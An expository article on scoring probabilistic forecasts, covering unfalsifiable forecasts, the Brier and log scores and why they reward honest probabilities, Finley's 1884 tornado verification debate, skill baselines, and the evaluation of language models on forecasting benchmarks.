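# Scoring hedged and unfalsifiable forecasts: why "it happens or it doesn't" tells us nothing, and what scoring rules do about it

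## What it takes to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what happened and giving a number to how closely they agree. Meteorologists, who have argued about how to do this since the nineteenth century, call it verification, and the practice has since spread to medicine, economics, intelligence work and online prediction tournaments. Scoring works only if some outcome could count against the forecast. A forecast that covers every possibility or is too vague to check can never be shown wrong, so readers learn nothing from it.

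There is a joke that every event has a probability of 50%, because either it happens or it doesn't. Walter Wagner, a science teacher, once made this argument seriously. In 2008 he sued in federal court to stop CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, from starting its Large Hadron Collider. The following April, he told the comedian John Oliver that the machine had a one in two chance of destroying the world, as Banks recounts in *The Daily Show does CERN* (2009). When Oliver asked for his reasoning, Wagner explained that something that can happen will either happen or not, "and so the best guess is 1 in 2". Oliver was not sure that probability worked that way. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who posted the exchange in *Mathematical Illiteracy* (2009), thought it might be the stupidest risk assessment he had ever seen.

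The argument confuses the statement "A or not A", which is true whatever happens and so has probability 1, with the claim that the event A has probability 50%. The first statement implies only that the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1, and it takes evidence to determine how that total divides between them. A die will either show a six or it won't, but the chance of a six is still one in six. The mathematics magazine Plus gives the same example with weather: it will either rain today or it won't, and a 0.3 chance of rain means that about 30 of 100 similar days would be wet.

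Counting the possible outcomes doesn't tell us how to divide probability among them either, because the count depends on how we list them. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a football prediction tournament in which a lazy entrant gives win, draw and loss a probability of one third each. If the organisers had asked only whether Brazil would win, the same entrant would have given a win a probability of one half, even though nothing about Brazil had changed.

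Wagner's 50% was a bad estimate, but it was a real claim about the world, whereas "it will destroy the world or it won't" would have been true and useless. The physicist Ted Bunn, in *The Daily Show on probability theory*, notes that one reasonable principle, in the absence of information, is to start from the least informative probabilities, which for two possibilities are 50% each. That principle didn't fit the collider, because people had relevant information. Cosmic rays constantly hit the atmosphere at similarly high energies, and the Earth is still here. Taking that and a good deal of other evidence into account, Bunn puts the probability of destruction at essentially zero.

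### Four kinds of empty forecast

The philosopher Karl Popper used almost this example in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, to distinguish empirical science from everything else. By his criterion, "It will rain here tomorrow" is an empirical statement, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because nothing could refute it. More generally, a statement is more informative when more possible observations would contradict it. Popper wrote of the laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say". He also insisted, against a common misreading, that statements that fail this test can still be meaningful, as the second rain statement is, and it is also true.

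Forecasts can end up forbidding nothing, or next to nothing, in four ways, and each calls for a different repair.

The simplest unfalsifiable forecast is a tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't". Few people say this seriously, but a list of scenarios that covers every possibility is equivalent, and so is "prices will rise unless they fall". Changing the probability doesn't help, because 100% is correct, so the forecaster needs a different question.

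A range that includes every possible value is as uninformative as a tautology: tomorrow's high in Paris will be between −90 and 60 degrees. But unlike tautologies, ranges can be more or less informative. A range of 0 to 30 degrees rules out some temperatures, and 14 to 17 rules out many more. Statisticians call the narrowness of a forecast its sharpness. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) points out that sharpness depends only on the forecast, so anyone can measure it before the outcome is known. The paper proposes scoring ranges on both their width and whether they contain the actual value.

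Forecasts can also be too vague to score, as with "this could happen", "a fair chance" or "before long". The speaker may have in mind an outcome that would prove the forecast wrong, but nobody else can tell what it is. Settling whether the forecast event happened requires a date and a threshold fixed beforehand, plus a number if the forecaster claims a degree of likelihood. Without them, the speaker can wait for the result before deciding what "before long" meant. Popper listed changing a definition when convenient among the ways of dodging a refutation. He conceded that logic alone does not exclude it, so the rules of the inquiry must exclude it.

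Forecasting 50% on everything is the exception. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an essay in the forecasting platform Metaculus's journal, calls the person who does this the "naive forecaster" and gives Wagner's reason for it, that the thing either happens or it doesn't. This forecaster is hard to fault on any single question, having given an even chance to whatever occurred. But 50% is a definite number, and giving it on many questions commits the forecaster to the claim that about half of the events will happen. The forecasts therefore have a little content, and they are the case that the mathematics of scoring handles best.

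### Why one outcome is rarely enough

A single day can prove a rain forecast wrong only if the forecaster gave rain a probability of 1 and the day stayed dry, or a probability of 0 and it rained. A forecaster who says 70% expects three such days in ten to be dry, and this may be one of them. Even a forecaster who says 99% allows a small chance of a dry day.

Even a long record does not logically refute a forecast of 70%. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, the weather on each day is independent of the others, and it rains on 40 of them. If 70% had been right every time, the chance of 40 or fewer wet days would be less than one in a billion, but not zero. Any sensible person would reject the forecasts by then, if not well before. But exactly where to set the cutoff is a choice of method, and it takes a fair number of forecasts before that choice arises.

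The simplest thing to check in such a record is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, events given 20% happen about 20% of the time, and so on. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published an early check of this kind in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), using 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast probability was below 20%, but only half the time when the probability was 80% or higher. Evidently, the forecasters could tell when rain was more likely, but their highest probabilities were much too high.

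Brier also recognized that close agreement between forecasts and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because that also depends on how often the forecaster gave probabilities near 0 or 1. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecast of a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

### The Brier score and the log score

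A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. The one that now bears Brier's name takes the gap between the probability and the outcome, counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, squares the gap, and averages over all the forecasts. With $q_i$ for the probability on occasion $i$ and $y_i$ for the outcome,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i - y_i)^2 .$$

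Lower is better: 0 is the best possible result and 1 the worst. (Brier's own version added up the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, and scores in the 1950 paper are twice what the modern formula gives.)

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who gave that outcome 100% scores 0. Any lower probability gives a negative score, and scores closer to zero are better.

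| Day | Stated chance of rain | Outcome | Squared gap | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 90% | rain | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Tuesday | 80% | rain | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| Wednesday | 70% | dry | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| Thursday | 20% | dry | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| Friday | 10% | dry | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Average | | | 0.118 | −0.37 |

Wednesday's 70% forecast accounts for most of the penalty under either score. One dry day doesn't refute the forecast, but the penalties add up if 70% keeps being too high.

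Whether it rains or not, the naive forecaster gets 0.25 on each of these days, or −0.69 under the log score. As MacKay observes, 50% is the point at which the outcome doesn't affect the score. That makes 50% a natural zero. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes one of the platform's scores as a log score rescaled this way, so that 50% earns 0 on a yes-or-no question, a perfect forecast earns 100, and a negative number means the forecaster did worse than chance.

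The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. According to Metaculus, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then occurs scores minus infinity, and no later success can repair the average. This fits the logic of the previous section well, since a forecast is refuted only when an outcome it gave a probability of 0 occurs. The Brier penalty for the same mistake is only 1, so later forecasts can still improve the average.

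### Why honesty pays

The gap is squared because simpler rules can reward exaggeration. One such rule awards the probability that the forecaster gave to the right answer, so that 80% on an event that happens scores 0.8. Metaculus gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will show a six. The honest answer, one in six, scores 0.72 on average, while 5% scores 0.80 and 0% scores 0.83. Penalising the unsquared gap has the same effect. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include the general result as an exercise, which is that under this penalty the best report is 1 if the forecaster believes the probability is above one half and 0 if below.

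A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery credit the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and trace the idea back at least to Good in 1952. The worry behind it was already in Brier's paper, which complained that verification schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", by which Brier meant forecasting something other than what they thought would occur. (People also use "hedging" for wording a forecast so that it cannot be wrong, which is a different trick.)

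The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ and reports $q$. With probability $p$ the event happens and the penalty is $(1-q)^2$. With probability $1-p$ it does not, and the penalty is $q^2$. The expected score is therefore

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p - 2pq + q^2 .$$

Adding and subtracting $p^2$ turns this into

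$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2 .$$

The forecaster's choice of report affects only the second term. That term is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = p$. Any other report, whether more or less extreme than $p$, worsens the expected score by the square of its distance from $p$.

A forecaster who believes 90% and says so has an expected Brier score of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Saying 50% instead adds $0.4^2 = 0.16$, which raises the expected score to 0.25, nearly three times as bad. On the log score, the same change moves the expectation from −0.33 to −0.69. Hedging at 50% avoids the large penalty when the 90% forecast would have been wrong, but it gives a worse score whenever that forecast would have been right, and a worse score on average.

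Slight hedging, however, barely worsens the expected score. Reporting 80% when you believe 90% raises your expected Brier score by 0.01. *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025), written for medical researchers, describes the penalty for slight errors as almost non-existent, and chance easily hides it. Hoessly simulated groups of 300 patients whose true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that gave every patient's exact risk had a median score of 0.167, but chance moved the score anywhere from 0.144 to 0.190 in 95% of the simulations. A model with random errors of up to 20 percentage points had a median of 0.179, well within that range. A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best score on average, but a few hundred cases may be too few to show the difference.

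Even under a proper scoring rule, forecasters may have reason to misstate their probabilities, depending on how the score is used. If only the winner gets a prize, they will try to finish first rather than maximize their expected score. MacKay admits that when he was leading a departmental football forecasting tournament with a few games to go, he switched to much more cautious probabilities to avoid losing. Someone in third place would instead be tempted to make wild forecasts and hope to get lucky.

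### What the forecaster pays for, and what comes free

The larger gap in the protection is that a forecaster's score can easily depend more on which questions they answer than on how well they answer them. The term $(q-p)^2$ depends on what the forecaster reports, but $p(1-p)$ depends only on the question, so honesty can't reduce it. On a fair coin, an honest forecaster can expect no better than 0.25. A perfect forecaster expects 0.09 on an event with a true probability of 10%, and 0.16 if the true probability is 20%. Hoessly notes that this ten-point difference in the underlying risk changes the score by 0.07, while a ten-point error in the forecast changes it by 0.01.

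A tautology is the extreme case of this. The probability of "rain or no rain" is 1, so the honest forecast is 1 and both terms are 0. The forecaster always gets a Brier score of 0, a log score of 0 and perfect calibration. Hoessly warns medical researchers to be suspicious of a Brier score of 0, because it requires forecasts of 0% or 100% that all prove right. On real patients, that suggests an error or a model fitted too closely to its data, whereas a series of tautologies produces the same score without any error.

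A Metaculus Journal essay explores allowing for easy questions by comparing a forecaster's actual score with the score they should expect if their own probabilities were right. That expected score is $q(1-q)$ for each report $q$. Someone who answers only easy questions should expect a low score, so getting one is no longer impressive. The essay also notes a flaw in this method. A naive forecaster who always reports 0.5 expects and gets 0.25, and someone who forecasts a tautology expects and gets 0, so both pass perfectly.

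Gneiting and Raftery state that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. In principle, this rules out comparing a score on "Will it rain or not?" with a score on "Will it rain?", because they are different questions. But outside a tournament, forecasters mostly choose their own questions, and they can choose safe ones that are far from tautologies. The American tornado forecasts of 1884, for example, scored well by predicting no tornado.

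In the made-up week above, the forecaster who leaned towards rain or no rain each morning scored 0.118, and a colleague who said 50% every day scored 0.25. A proper scoring rule penalises the colleague's forecasts if they had any inkling of the weather, but not if they had none, because 50% was then the honest report. A third person, who said each morning with complete certainty that it would rain or it wouldn't, scored 0, the best of the three, and properness does nothing to penalise that tautology.

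## Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884: high marks for safe predictions

In March 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day Finley took the latest weather maps and declared each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States either "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. A "favorable" forecast counted as correct if a funnel cloud appeared inside the district in that time, and an "unfavorable" one if none did. In July Finley published the results for March, April and May, and reported that generally more than 95% of the forecasts had been correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

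| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "favorable" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "unfavorable" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that anyone could have done better without looking at a weather map. Predicting "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

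Finley and the "never" forecaster agree on all 2,703 occasions when Finley forecast no tornado, so they differ only on his 100 warnings. Finley was right on 28 of those and the "never" forecaster on 72. A warning therefore raises the expected percentage correct only if a tornado is more likely than not. In March only 6 of Finley's 43 warnings came true. But 8 of the 10 warnings in the eight-hour forecasts for May did, and there Finley beat "never" by 98.6% to 97.5%.

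Unlike a tautology, "no tornado" can be wrong, and it was wrong 51 times. It scored well because tornadoes are rare and percentage correct counts every period without one as a success. This measure also treats a missed tornado as no worse than a false alarm. Nichols, another contributor to the debate, objected in 1890 that an event's importance matters as well as its likelihood, so a probability too low to justify an ordinary forecast might well justify a tornado warning.

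### Two measures that give "never" a zero

Gilbert first excluded the 2,680 easy successes, in which Finley correctly forecast no tornado. That leaves 123 occasions with a warning, a tornado or both. Finley correctly forecast a tornado on 28 of them, for a score of 28/123 = 0.228. Gilbert wasn't satisfied with this ratio because it still depends on how common the event is. The "no tornado" forecasts get 0.966 when scored the same way.

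So Gilbert also subtracted the hits that luck would produce. Someone who scattered 100 warnings at random over 2,803 occasions, 51 of which had tornadoes, would expect 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits. Taking these off the top and the bottom of the ratio gives

$$\frac{28 - 1.8}{123 - 1.8} = 0.216 .$$

The "never" forecaster issues no warnings, so the actual hits and the hits expected by chance are both zero. The denominator contains only the 51 missed tornadoes, so the score is 0/51 = 0.

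The philosopher C. S. Peirce took a different route that November. Suppose that an infallible forecaster makes some share of the forecasts, and that someone guessing at random makes the rest, calling a tornado equally often whatever the weather is about to do. All the false alarms then come from the guesser, who adds the same amount to the hit rate as to the false-alarm rate. Subtracting one rate from the other leaves the infallible share:

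$$\frac{28}{51} - \frac{72}{2{,}752} = 0.549 - 0.026 = 0.523 .$$

For "never" this is 0 − 0 = 0. Someone who forecast a tornado every time would score 1 − 1 = 0, and Gilbert's measure gives that forecaster zero too.

Finley's forecasts therefore score 0.216 on Gilbert's measure and 0.523 on Peirce's. The gap comes mostly from the false alarms, which hardly affect Peirce's score because he divides them by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, notes that Peirce's measure comes close to the hit rate when the event is rare. If Finley had raised 144 false alarms instead of 72 and caught the same 28 tornadoes, Peirce's score would have fallen only to 0.497, while Gilbert's would have fallen to 0.130. Which measure is fairer depends on how much harm a needless warning does.

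Some contemporaries doubted that any single number could adequately score forecasts. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle, who also proposed a measure, complained in 1888 that subtracting chance from mixed percentages merely "renders their worthlessness less apparent". The climatologist Wladimir Köppen preferred to ask what weather followed each kind of forecast. For month-ahead temperature forecasts in Hamburg, cold weather followed 50% of the "warm" forecasts and 54% of the "cold" ones, so the forecasts were no better than chance. For daily forecasts, the figures were 8% and 95%.

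Finley does well on the same test. Tornadoes followed 28% of his "favorable" forecasts and 0.9% of his "unfavorable" ones, so a tornado was about 33 times as likely after a "favorable" forecast. The "never" forecaster, who issues only one kind of forecast, can't separate dangerous days from safe ones. Finley plainly knew something about tornadoes, even though a lower percentage of his forecasts were correct.

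### Skill is relative to a baseline

We can learn little from a high score until we know what someone without special knowledge would have scored. The meteorologist H. H. Clayton wrote in 1889 that forecasts become valuable only when they beat what one could achieve by stating well-known facts about the local climate, since everyone ought to know those already. By this standard, a score of 40% can be better than one of 97%. Seasonal forecasters who choose between three categories would be right a third of the time by guessing, so 40% shows some skill.

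For probabilities, the usual way to make the comparison is the Brier skill score:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's Brier score}}{\text{baseline's Brier score}} .$$

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who only matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. The score therefore depends on the choice of baseline. If we read Finley's "favorable" as 100% and "unfavorable" as 0%, his Brier score is the share of forecasts he got wrong, 95/2,803 = 0.034. His skill is 0.86 against a baseline of saying 50% every time, which has a Brier score of 0.25, but −0.86 against a baseline of always saying "never", which has a Brier score of 0.018.

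But "favorable for tornadoes" need not mean that a tornado is certain. Suppose that Finley had said 28% instead of "favorable" and 0.9% instead of "unfavorable", matching how often tornadoes actually occurred after each forecast. His Brier score would have been 0.0153. A constant forecast of the base rate, 1.8% (51 tornadoes in 2,803 occasions), would have scored 0.0179, so Finley's skill would have been 0.14. Doolittle's measure of 1885 gives the same number. This calculation favors Finley, because nobody could have known the frequencies in advance. Still, it suggests that much of his poor showing came from turning a moderate probability into a yes.

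The base rate in that comparison also comes from hindsight. Clayton objected that Gilbert's measure uses the frequency of tornadoes in the forecast period itself, when a real competing forecaster would have had only earlier records. Murphy agrees that this understates skill, because forecasters get no credit for recognizing that a season will be unusual.

### Baseline points and peer points

Metaculus publishes scores against two different baselines. Its baseline score is the rescaled log score on which a perfect forecast earns 100. On yes-or-no questions, the values that Metaculus lists fit the formula

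$$100 \times (1 + \log_2 p),$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Since $\log_2 0.5 = -1$, 50% earns exactly zero whatever the outcome. With eight options the zero point moves to one in eight, because the baseline gives every outcome the same probability.

The peer score compares the forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It is the average difference between the forecaster's log score and each other person's, times 100. Suppose that three people forecast one event:

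| Forecast | Baseline, if yes | Baseline, if no | Peer, if yes | Peer, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +85 | −232 | +35 | −115 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +18 | −11 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −53 | +126 |

The points in each peer column add up to zero, because every gain is someone else's loss. A 50% forecast is no longer neutral. It loses 53 points if the event happens, and gains 126 if the event doesn't happen and the others were too confident.

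The difference between baseline and peer scores matters most on easy questions. Someone who gives a one in six chance that a fair die will show a six can expect 35 baseline points without any special skill. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event with a true probability of 1% earns 92 on average. The average baseline score on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions was 13 in November 2023, so a forecaster who answered only questions like these would look exceptionally skilled. They would earn almost no peer points, because the other forecasters would also say about 1%.

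Metaculus acknowledges that forecasters could get decent peer scores just by copying the community prediction displayed on the site. This prediction is roughly the median of everyone's forecasts, and it usually scores better than most of the forecasters who contribute to it. Many tournament questions therefore hide it at first.

### Picking the questions

Even a perfect forecaster's Brier score depends on how uncertain the events are, so forecasters can improve their scores by choosing questions whose answers are nearly certain. The blog post *Can you cheat the Brier score?* shows how easy this is. Metaculus asked whether SpaceX would land people on Mars before 2030. The post imagines a rival site, "Metaculus Prime", which asks about 2020 instead. Equally able forecasters would get better scores there because the answer is closer to certain.

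What prompted the post was a podcast in which Metaculus's Anthony Aguirre reported a Brier score of 0.072 over about 80 questions. The interviewer, Julia Galef, replied that it sounded low but that she had no frame of reference. She was right to hesitate. A perfect forecaster would expect that score if every event had a true probability of about 92% or 8%, so the number may reflect great skill on hard questions or ordinary skill on easy ones. (The post does not accuse Aguirre of choosing questions to lower the score.)

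Overconfidence is also hard to detect in forecasts of near-certain events. Suppose a forecaster says 100% for each of fifty unrelated events whose true probability is 99%. There is a 60% chance that all fifty happen, which would give the forecaster a perfect Brier score of 0, slightly better than the 0.0001 of an honest forecaster who said 99%. Under the log score a single failure would bring an infinite penalty, but the forecaster may stop forecasting before one occurs.

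### Same questions, or adjusted ones

One remedy is to make all forecasters answer the same questions. Nobody then gains from an easier set, but an easy set can still inflate everyone's score. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) faced Finley's problem in *Hindcast*, which tests language models on old questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. Of the 3,427 questions with a yes-or-no result, 83% had turned out No, so a model that always said No would have been 83% accurate. The researchers chose 216 questions, 106 Yes and 110 No, so that always giving the same answer would bring no advantage.

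The models could search an archive of Reddit posts, and Ye and colleagues kept only questions on which the archive strongly supported the side that later won. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, object that such a set favours questions that the archive already answers. Models tested on the same questions can be compared fairly, but their scores may not carry over to questions chosen differently.

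If forecasters can skip questions, they may be scored on different questions even when they were all given the same set. In Metaculus tournaments, a skipped question earns zero peer points, which is better than the negative score a weak forecaster could expect. To encourage people to answer everything, the site makes prizes proportional to the square of the total score. In Wang and colleagues' test, two OpenAI models declined to answer some political questions, and the researchers scored them on the rest.

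When forecasters have answered different but overlapping sets of questions, we can compare them on the questions they share. This fails when there is no overlap, as has happened on ForecastBench, a running test of language models. ForecastBench keeps adding questions about future events, drawn from prediction markets and from databases of economic and other statistics. Its human baseline comes from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, who answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the newest models share no questions with the initial superforecaster sample.

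ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{Brier score} - \text{difficulty of the question} + \text{average difficulty}.$$

For the database questions, ForecastBench estimates difficulty from the scores of all the forecasting methods it has tested. Suppose the average difficulty is 0.125. A forecaster who scores 0.04 on an easy question with difficulty 0.05 gets an adjusted score of 0.115. Another who scores 0.18 on a hard question with difficulty 0.20 gets 0.105, which is the better score.

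On these adjusted scores, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the comparison is an extrapolation, because the people and the AI systems never forecast the same questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. An error of a few hundredths in the difficulty estimates between 2024 and 2026 could create or erase a gap of the size in dispute. The institute had earlier put the superforecasters' lead at only 0.017.

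### Language models against three baselines

How good today's models look depends heavily on what we compare them with. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 settled Polymarket questions without any news, search or prices. About half of the questions came from after the models' assumed training cutoffs. On those, a constant forecast at the base rate, the share of questions that turned out Yes, had a Brier score of about 0.216. The table converts the models' Brier scores into skill scores against 50% and against the base rate.

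| Model | Brier score | Skill against 50% | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 27% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 24% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 23% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 16% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 6% | −8% |

All six models score better than a forecaster who always says 50%. Compared with a forecaster who always gives the base rate, the four Claude models keep about half of their advantage, the larger Qwen model is statistically indistinguishable from that forecaster, and the smaller one scores worse. Clayton's objection applies here too, because the researchers took the base rate from the test questions themselves. Nobody could have known that rate exactly beforehand, though a rough guess from earlier markets might have done nearly as well.

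As *Beyond Brier* points out, subtracting the same baseline from every model's score on a shared question set shifts all the scores equally, so the ranking stays the same. But whether the top model has shown any skill depends on the baseline.

How easy the questions are can also decide which model scores higher when models answer different question sets. Wang and colleagues report results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect forecasts score 100, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. They posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 and let eight models search for evidence published before that date. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 58.4. In an earlier run on 300 Polymarket questions from March, DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 61.8 using a news archive.

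The March score looks better, but only 22% of those questions turned out Yes, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored 58.4. In July 62% turned out Yes, and forecasting 62% every time would have scored only about 51.5. Measured against these base rates, GPT-6 Astra's skill was about 27% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's about 16%. Measured against a constant 50% forecast, they are 31% and 42%, which reverses the order. The questions and search tools also differed, so this doesn't settle which model is better, but it shows how much a lopsided set of questions can contribute to a good score.

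Wang and colleagues also count the questions on which the models did worse on average than a constant 50%, and find that about a quarter stayed in that group with or without search. This doesn't by itself show that the models forecast badly. Even a perfect forecaster who says 70% will score worse than a constant 50% on the three questions in ten where the event doesn't happen.

A prediction market is a much tougher baseline, because its price reflects what traders knew at the time. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events and warned that raw Brier scores can mislead without such a comparison. GPT-5, the best of the five models they highlight, scored 0.184, which is 26% better than the 0.25 expected from guessing. But the market scored 0.187, and each score had a margin of error of 0.006. The models had also seen the latest market prices, so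 they could have tied with the market by repeating them. Simulated bets on GPT-5's forecasts returned 94 cents for each dollar staked.

The July 2026 test was stricter in this respect, because Wang and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites. On 54 questions with a matching Polymarket price, every model trailed the market without search tools. With full search, six of the eight finished between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. This is a real achievement for systems that had to gather the evidence themselves, but it does not show that any of them beats the market. At this level, 2.7 points on the index is roughly 0.02 on the Brier score. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate in *Foresight Arena* that an 80% chance of detecting an edge of that size requires about 350 settled forecasts.

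Some of the markets also attracted little money. Of the 54 questions, 33 came directly from Polymarket, and half of those drew less than about $10,400 in total bets, so their prices may have reflected the opinions of very few people.

Entrants can see the market price on ForecastBench's market questions, and *The copier line* calculates that someone who submitted that price as their forecast would score 70.93 on the Brier Index. Superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher, and the best AI system, from a company called Cassi, scored 5.67 points higher. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the copier. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, though the superforecasters and Cassi, which other people had singled out in advance, did significantly better without it. The same analysis found that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points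 in four months because ForecastBench had moved the reference point for the index, while their adjusted score stayed the same.

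## A 50% chance of rain every day: calibration without information

Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster has noticed the pattern and says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every morning. After any even number of days, both are perfectly calibrated, since rain followed all the 100% forecasts, none of the 0% forecasts and half the 50% forecasts. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0 and the second's is 0.25. Foster and Hart (2022) use this example in *Calibeating* to argue that we should judge experts by their Brier scores and not by calibration alone.

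A timid forecaster has also noticed the pattern but says only 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one. It rains after every 75% forecast and never after a 25% forecast, so this forecaster is badly calibrated. Yet anyone who listened for a couple of weeks would know exactly when to carry an umbrella. The timid forecaster is off by 0.25 every day, which gives a Brier score of 0.25² = 0.0625, a quarter of the naive forecaster's. A calibration check, however, ranks the naive forecaster higher. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, make the same comparison with a forecaster who says 90% and 10%, and suggest that calibration may be a weak criterion that is easily met.

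### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score gets the order right because it contains a calibration check and something else besides. To separate them, sort the days into groups, one for each probability the forecaster used. Suppose that the forecaster said $q_k$ on the $n_k$ days of group $k$, and that it rained on a share $\bar y_k$ of them. On any one of those days, with outcome $y$, the error is

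$$y - q_k = (y - \bar y_k) + (\bar y_k - q_k).$$

Square both sides and average over the group. The cross term disappears, because the deviations $y - \bar y_k$ add up to zero. The average of $(y - \bar y_k)^2$ is $\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)$, the usual variance of a set of ones and zeros. Weighting each group by its size then gives

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k - q_k)^2}_{\text{calibration score}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)}_{\text{refinement score}} .$$

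Lower is better for both parts. The calibration score measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group, regardless of the probability the forecaster gave that group.

| Forecaster | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% in turn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% and 25% in turn | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
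| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Listeners can easily correct for the timid forecaster by reading "75%" as "certain", but no reinterpretation helps with the naive forecaster, who gives the same forecast before wet and dry days. A forecaster who says 0% before every wet day and 100% before every dry one has the worst possible Brier score, 1, but a perfect refinement score. Listeners who know this record can reverse the forecasts.

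We can split Finley's Brier score of 0.034 in the same way, into 0.019 for calibration and 0.015 for refinement. So more than half of it came from forecasting a definite yes when the chance was 28%.

Sanders published this split in 1963 and Allan Murphy, the later historian of the Finley affair, in 1972. A year later Murphy divided the refinement score again. With $\bar y$ for the base rate over the whole record,

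$$\text{refinement score} = \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} .$$

Uncertainty is the Brier score of someone who always forecasts the base rate, and resolution is how much of that score a forecaster removes by sorting the days. (Murphy called the calibration score reliability.) In the alternating weather, uncertainty is 0.25 for everyone. The two forecasters who noticed the pattern remove all of it, and the naive forecaster removes none. Finley removed 14% of the uncertainty he faced, which is the skill score worked out in the previous section.

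The statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg extended the two-part split to all proper scoring rules in the early 1980s. They also had an example much like Foster and Hart's. Masnadi-Shirazi (2013) retells it in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*. In DeGroot and Fienberg's terms, a calibrated forecaster who always says 50% is the least refined, and one who says only 0% or 100% and is always right is the most refined.

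Masnadi-Shirazi explains that forecasters don't become more refined just by making bolder forecasts. Suppose a certain air pressure means a 70% chance of rain. Whether a forecaster says 70% or 100% on days with that reading, those days include the same mixture of wet and dry ones. The forecaster who says 100% is only worse calibrated. Masnadi-Shirazi concludes that calibrated forecasters can differ in refinement only if they draw on different evidence.

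Calibration is still useful. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, points out that it tells us how many events will happen, but not which ones. This is enough when every event matters equally. For example, a shop ordering umbrellas for the season could use the naive forecaster's 50%.

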